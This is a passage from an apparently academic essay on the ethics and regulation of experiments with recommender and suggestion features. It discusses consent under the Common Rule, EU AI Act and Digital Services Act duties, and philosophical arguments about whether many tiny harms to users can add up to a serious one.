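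Facebook's experiment would have failed the exemption on at least two counts, because it lasted a week and users didn't know they were taking part. The paper also doesn't mention a minimum age. A study that fails the exemption needs some form of review, but it isn't forbidden. A review board can waive consent for a low-risk study that couldn't practicably be done otherwise, so a board might have approved this one.

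A laboratory study in which adults agree to spend ten minutes choosing among suggested replies would probably be exempt. Most tests that companies run on live products would not be, even for a feature as harmless as a suggested "Thanks!", because they last for days or weeks and users haven't knowingly agreed to them. However, the Common Rule generally doesn't apply to these tests. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that platforms rarely tell users about A/B tests and that the risk is usually minimal. For sensitive topics or manipulative methods, it recommends that researchers get consent or explain the experiment afterwards.

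The exemption is therefore stricter than the argument for light scrutiny of suggestion features, because it requires participants to know that they are in a study, even when the stakes are low. A company following the spirit of the rule could skip formal review for small changes but would still tell users that it tests such changes on them.

### Scrutiny by purpose and by size in the EU

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what they are for. It bans a few practices, including manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm. Some systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, count as high-risk, and their makers will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Lighter rules require companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. The Act sets no special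 duties for most other systems, and the European Commission gave recommender systems as an example of these when the Act entered into force in 2024.

The European Parliament wanted to classify the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms as high-risk, but the final Act left this out. Under the Act, a system is high-risk if someone intends to use it to influence how people vote, so a feed that shifts political opinions as a side effect, as X's did in the 2023 experiment, is not high-risk on that ground.

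The Digital Services Act instead adds duties according to size. They apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. At least once a year, these services must assess whether their design, including their recommender systems, creates serious risks, for example to public health, elections and the well-being of minors. They must reduce the risks they find, pay for independent audits and offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user.

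| Feature | AI Act | Extra duties for size under the Digital Services Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggested replies in Gmail | Not high-risk in ordinary use | None, because private email is not an online platform |
| Google autocomplete | Not high-risk in ordinary use | Yes, as part of a very large search engine |
| Chatbot follow-up questions | The company must disclose that users are dealing with AI | Only if the service counts as a very large platform or search engine |
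| TikTok and Facebook feeds | Not high-risk in ordinary use, but the ban on harmful manipulation applies | Yes |
| Code completion | Not high-risk in ordinary use | None |

The Hand formula supports the size rule, because a large audience multiplies the expected harm while the cost of an audit grows much less. But the number of users is a crude measure of stakes. A small app for people with eating disorders could do more damage with a careless ranking than a huge recipe-sharing platform, yet only the recipe platform would owe the extra duties. Gmail's suggestions reach an enormous number of people without triggering those duties, which may be acceptable because each suggestion can have so little effect.

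### Adding up harms that nobody notices

Kramer and colleagues took tiny effects seriously because they estimated that, at Facebook's scale in early 2013, even their smallest effect would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. Whether that matters morally depends on whether many tiny harms can add up to a serious one.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong even if its effect on each person is too small to notice. He imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom used to turn up the current on one victim's machine a thousand times, until the pain was severe. They then change their method. Each torturer presses a button once, which turns up the current very slightly for all thousand victims. Together, the thousand tiny increases leave every victim in as much pain as before, but no torturer has made anyone's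 pain noticeably worse. Parfit concludes that each still acts wrongly, because together they cause great suffering.

In Parfit's case, the tiny harms all fall on the same people, each of whom ends up in agony, whereas Facebook's figure adds up one-word changes across different people, none of whom need have suffered much. Many philosophers doubt that harms spread out in this way can outweigh a grave one. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T.M. Scanlon imagines a technician, Jones, who is trapped under equipment in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once however many people are watching, because no viewer's disappointment comes close to Jones's suffering.

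Alastair Norcross replies that people constantly accept such trades. A much lower speed limit would save lives, but most people think the convenience of faster driving justifies some deaths. One answer is that drivers share both the convenience and the risk, whereas Jones gets nothing from the match. Alex Voorhoeve takes a middle position, that smaller harms can together outweigh a larger one only if each is serious enough to compare with it. On that view, many broken arms might outweigh a death, but no number of dull suggestions could.

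To separate these issues, suppose a company tests a new ranking and asks users to rate their mood from 0 to 100. Scores normally follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. The new ranking lowers the average by 0.4 points, or 0.02 standard deviations, which matches the largest effects in Facebook's experiment. That drop could come from everyone feeling slightly worse, or from one user in a hundred feeling much worse. The last row shows what would happen if the company made a hundred changes like the one in the second row and their effects added up.

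| What happens | Drop for each person affected | Average drop | Scores below 10 per 100,000 users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 620 |
| Everyone feels slightly worse | 0.4 | 0.4 | 660 |
| One person in 100 feels much worse | 40 | 0.4 | 920 |
| A hundred slight changes add up | 40 | 40 | 31,000 |

Scanlon's example suggests that the third row is worse than the second, although someone who simply adds up harms would call them equally bad, since a million users lose 400,000 points in total in both. In the second row, nobody has much to complain about, and a modest benefit to users could justify the change. In the third, 10,000 people are in serious trouble, and a slightly more entertaining feed for the rest is a poor justification.

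Kramer and colleagues reported only averages, so we can't tell from their results which of these rows is closer to what happened. The effect may have been trivial for everyone, or worse for a few people who were already depressed. The tiny average is reassuring about the typical user but much less so about those few.

The last row is Parfit's case, except that a single company presses all the buttons. The company could truthfully say that no single change made a noticeable difference, but that would not excuse the result. If several companies each make some of the changes, each is closer to one of Parfit's torturers. Real effects may not simply add up, because people get used to changes and some changes cancel others out. But a company that releases hundreds of changes a year has no reason to assume that their effects will cancel out.

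A company that dismisses tiny harms should also be careful about counting tiny benefits. If a fraction of a second of annoyance is too small to matter, so is a fraction of a second saved, and multiplying that saving by a billion users does not make it a strong reason to accept serious harm to a few of them.

The company can detect both worrying patterns. To find the pattern in the third row, it can compare how many people in each group have very low scores, as well as the averages. To find the one in the fourth, it can keep a small group of users on the old version for several months and see whether they end up better off, provided it has no strong reason to think the old version is dangerous. Both checks are experiments on users, so a rule that discouraged companies from testing would also make it harder to discover whom their routine changes were hurting.
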